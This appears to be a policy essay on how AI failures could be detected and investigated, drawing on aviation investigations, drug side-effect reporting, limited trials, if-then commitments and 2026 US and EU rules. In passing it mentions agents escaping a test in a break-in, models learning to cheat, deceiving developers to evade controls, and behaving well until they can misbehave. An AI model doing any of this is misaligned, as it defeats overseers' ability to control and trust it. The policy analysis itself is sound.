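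When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause. The board can't write rules or punish anyone, so it has no earlier decisions to defend. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. Airlines and manufacturers lend the board their engineers but may not send lawyers, and nobody can use the board's report on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* quotes one of the board's slogans, "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident." A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so companies also share an interest in finding out what happened.

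The same article calls the board's investigations one reason for the dramatic improvement in air safety. 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. Better engines, training and collision warnings also helped, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of investigation and reporting.

Even in aviation, people sometimes collect warnings and do nothing with them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come too close there. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it.

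### What AI would need to copy aviation

The NTSB has already investigated AI failures on the roads, including the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown in a Tesla. The Florida Highway Patrol had blamed the driver of a truck crossing the road, and the federal highway safety agency had concluded that Brown should have been watching. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the NTSB found that Autopilot had been driving for 37 and a half of the trip's 40 minutes, and that Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of them. He had touched it eight times, in response to warnings. This suggested that drivers other than Brown were also treating the car as if it could drive itself.

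But the investigators could not determine from the data why the car had failed to detect the truck. They also depended on Tesla's goodwill, since they needed one of its engineers to help extract and interpret it. Both problems would be worse with a large language model, which can fail in ways that even its developer can't explain. No AI investigation board has the NTSB's legal powers, and METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

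AI companies also have less reason to help each other. A failure at one company may send its customers to a rival, and a full account of what went wrong could disclose trade secrets or help attackers. Lessons go out of date sooner, because an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for 30 years, while an AI company may replace a model within months. But companies reuse training methods from one model to the next, so a lesson about how agents learn to cheat could still apply after the model is replaced.

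The AI Incident Database imitates aviation's public records but has no investigators, so it relies on news coverage. Richards and colleagues report that since the database began seeking official responses, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. They contrast this with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Because the authorities published detailed findings, a researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, some of them in the company's organisation and culture.

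Confidential reporting would be easier to copy than investigation because nobody would need to understand the model's inner workings before warning others. An engineer who saw agents escape from a test could tell a neutral body, which would remove the company's name and alert the other developers. This would still miss anything employees did not notice, and with so few leading developers, it might be hard to describe an incident without revealing which company was involved.

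### Adverse-event reports

Harm from a drug, unlike harm from a plane crash, reaches people one at a time, in thousands of places, so each doctor may see a single case and dismiss it. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects, known as adverse events, and look for patterns. Drug manufacturers in the United States must report them, and doctors and patients can choose to.

This worked quickly for RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that American regulators approved in August 1998. By the following July, they had received 15 reports of infants with a rare kind of bowel obstruction. Officials recommended suspending vaccination that month, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The trials had been too small to establish the risk, but later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at very roughly 1 in 10,000.

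A common way to find such patterns is to compare the share of reports about one product that mention a particular problem with the share for other products. If 60 of 2,000 reports about one chatbot mention self-harm, and 200 of 20,000 reports about all other chatbots do, the shares are 3 percent and 1 percent, a ratio of 3. British drug regulators have treated a ratio of 2 or more as a reason to investigate, if there are at least three cases and the difference is statistically significant.

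The ratio can be informative even though most people never report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the typical study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. Underreporting wouldn't change the ratio if people were equally likely to report every harm from every product, but they aren't. A widely publicized lawsuit about one chatbot would probably prompt more of its users to report self-harm, and the ratio would rise even if the chatbot were no worse than its rivals. Without usage figures, no one can work out from the ratio how common the harm is.

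Reports are also poor at detecting harms that are already common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, when a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Depression among chatbot users would be hard to trace for the same reason. Reporting can also fail at the first of the filters between a harm and a public record if nobody knows that AI was involved.

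In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined 11 American reporting systems to work out how one for AI should operate. They recommend that, at first, only developers be required to report, and only for a short list of severe events. Users and other businesses could report lesser harms voluntarily. People who report to voluntary systems are often protected from lawsuits or penalties. Where possible, reports would go to existing regulators, so a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the Food and Drug Administration.

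Gailmard and colleagues recommend a short list of severe events because trivial reports can overwhelm a regulator. This is a serious risk for AI, since chatbots make millions of harmless mistakes and the government has few people to read about them. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. But officials have to choose the events in advance, and a new kind of failure may not be on the list. To address this, Gailmard and colleagues would review the list regularly and learn from the voluntary reports.

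### Trying a product on a few people first

Adverse-event reports arrive after a product is on sale. A government could learn sooner by requiring the developer to test the product on a limited number of people first. Many economists would prefer to tax the developer for any harm the product does to others and let the developer decide how much testing to do. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this approach can fail when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

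Take a product that would earn its developer $100 million. The regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $40 million. If the developer pays for the harm after it happens, it expects to make $60 million, so it releases the product. The tax would give the right result if both expected the same harm.

An upfront tax based on the regulator's estimate would stop this release, but it would not make the developer run the right kind of test. An optimistic developer also overestimates the chance that a test will lead to a profitable product, so it tests on too many people. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more heavily, but it can't observe developers' beliefs, and optimistic developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

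Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule that works without this information. If the regulator expects little harm, it lets the developer release the product to everyone. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of test users. After the test, it either approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The best number of test users, up to a limit of *κ*, is

*m* = *κ* × (*αΛN* / *κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

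Here *N* is the population. A test with *m* users has a (*m*/*κ*)^*α* chance of giving a useful result, where *κ* is the number of test users that would guarantee one and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. *Λ* is the value of a useful result to each member of the population, divided by the expected net harm from one test user.

If *N* is 10 million, *κ* is 100,000, *α* is 0.5 and *Λ* is 0.01, the regulator should allow 25,000 test users, which gives a 50 percent chance of a useful result. A test on 100,000 people would be certain to produce one, but its expected harm would cancel the entire benefit. A developer that put *Λ* at 0.015 would want 56,250 test users, more than twice as many.

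In the model, this rule gives the best outcome even if the developer could never pay for the harm, because withdrawing a product does not depend on anyone's assets. But the model treats the regulator's expectations as correct, so it can't show what happens when an overcautious regulator blocks a good product. It also assumes that people can reverse an early release and the harm grows in proportion to the number of users.

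Britain's financial regulator introduced trials with limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since copied the idea. Governments have similarly allowed self-driving cars first in certain places and conditions. These examples show that limited release is practical, but they don't show that regulators choose the right size of test.

### What a short trial would miss

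A trial can be too small to detect rare injuries. If 25,000 people used a product for three months without a serious injury, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 8,300. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be a 78 percent chance that nobody in the trial was injured, even if the product injured thousands of people after its general release.

A trial can also be too short. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked DES to a rare cancer that some of the women's daughters had developed between the ages of 15 and 22. No trial that ended when the babies were born could have found this, however many women took part. Similarly, a three-month trial of an AI companion for children would reveal little about how those children would form friendships as adults,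 and a short trial of a coding assistant could not show how much skill a programmer would lose over ten years.

Like a laboratory test, a small trial can miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product, such as effects on a national election. It can also fail to expose an AI system that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

One partial remedy is to keep studying the trial group after the general release. If programmers' skills dropped after two years of use, for instance, that would be an early sign of what ten years might do. Researchers would also need to persuade a comparison group to go without the product, which would get harder as it became popular. The legal scholar Matthew Wansley, in a passage that Kolt quotes, points out that some risks stay hidden for decades, so if a regulator banned the product until the experiment was over, the ban would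 hardly be temporary.

### Kolt's five principles

Since each method misses some harms, Kolt argues for using many of them together. Kolt sets out five principles of "algorithmic preparedness", which are meant to guide lawmakers and are not a finished set of rules:

1. Governments should try to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm from AI.
2. They should use a range of different methods that are unlikely to fail together.
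3. Regulation should keep working as AI systems multiply and take on harder tasks.
4. Governments should keep trying new methods and measuring how well they work.
5. When they weigh costs and benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

To follow the first principle, officials would need better information. Kolt suggests that they test leading models themselves, require developers to report on their own systems, and protect or even pay employees who disclose serious dangers. Kolt also noted in 2024 that a public database listed failures of AI products, but that nothing similar existed for failures during research and development, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

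The second principle depends on the methods being independent. If three checks each miss a danger 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³). If all three rely on the same report from the developer, they may all miss it 20 percent of the time. For the third principle, Kolt recommends automated auditing, because there will never be enough people to check every decision that AI systems make. This could conflict with the second principle, since an AI auditor may miss the same problems as the system it checks.

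Kolt illustrates the fourth principle with a scheme that pays people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems. Officials would randomly offer different rewards to different groups to see which worked best, then secretly plant some flaws to see whether anyone found them. Nobody knows how much is missing from any kind of incident record, and planting flaws would help estimate this. If people found 12 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, there might be about 50 real flaws in total. The estimate would be too low if real flaws were harder to find than the planted ones.

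The fifth principle is the most disputable. Kolt draws on Cass Sunstein's work on "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is usually a poor guide for governments but can make sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities. But people can imagine a catastrophe under almost any AI policy, so maximin gives little help in choosing between them. A ban, for example, might leave the most powerful systems to a reckless government. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes could also lead to precautions stronger than a calibrated response. Kolt accepts that regulation could backfire and that doing nothing isn't automatically safe.

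### Rules that take effect when a stated sign appears

People could avoid some arguments about what a warning sign means by agreeing beforehand how they will respond to it. American stock exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. Trading stopped four times under this rule in March 2020, and nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough.

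Holden Karnofsky proposed similar rules for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong protection against theft and misuse. The rule places little burden on the company while models lack that ability, so people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on it. It also makes feedback arrive earlier, because the company responds to a test result rather than an attack.

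The sign has to be measurable, and measurements can be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 80 percent of the time but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. The first response should therefore impose little burden and be easy to reverse, such as a short delay for further tests, with stronger measures if those confirm the danger.

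A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 percent. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the markets closed early twice in the first week. The government then dropped the rule. AI developers might likewise train a model to score just below a threshold. A company can also rewrite its own rule when it becomes inconvenient, unless a law prevents this.

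These rules do nothing about dangers that have no measurable signs. They work better for dangerous abilities, which researchers can test for, than for slow harms such as the loss of skills.

### What is in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require serious AI incidents to be reported. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

| Measure | Binding? | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
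|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports on the most powerful models | Yes | Deaths and other serious harm linked to a model | Most near misses |
| EU reports on high-risk uses, such as hiring | Yes, but mostly from December 2027 | Serious failures in particular products | Harms that nobody traces to AI |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Injuries from loss of control, and some cases of deception | Most harm from everyday chatbot use |
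| Federal access before release | No | Dangerous abilities that testers can find within weeks | Harms that take months or years |
| White House accord | No | Weak safety controls inside companies | Harms that appear only after release |

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. European officials seem to be paying attention to failures, since *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that recent AI incidents were on the agenda of the European AI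 Board's September meeting.

The Act also requires suppliers of AI for high-risk uses to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, including those that define which uses count as high-risk, so this duty will probably have little effect before then. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and describes the changes as mostly a way to gain time.

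Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

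The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July break-in met these conditions. The emergency office keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, so other developers may wait a long time for lessons they could use immediately.

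President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago* (2026). The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, but it is far too short to find out how the model affects the people who use it.

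On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to several in early December. By 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its progress.

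The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access is close to what went wrong in July, so a competent auditor might well have found the weakness. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had.
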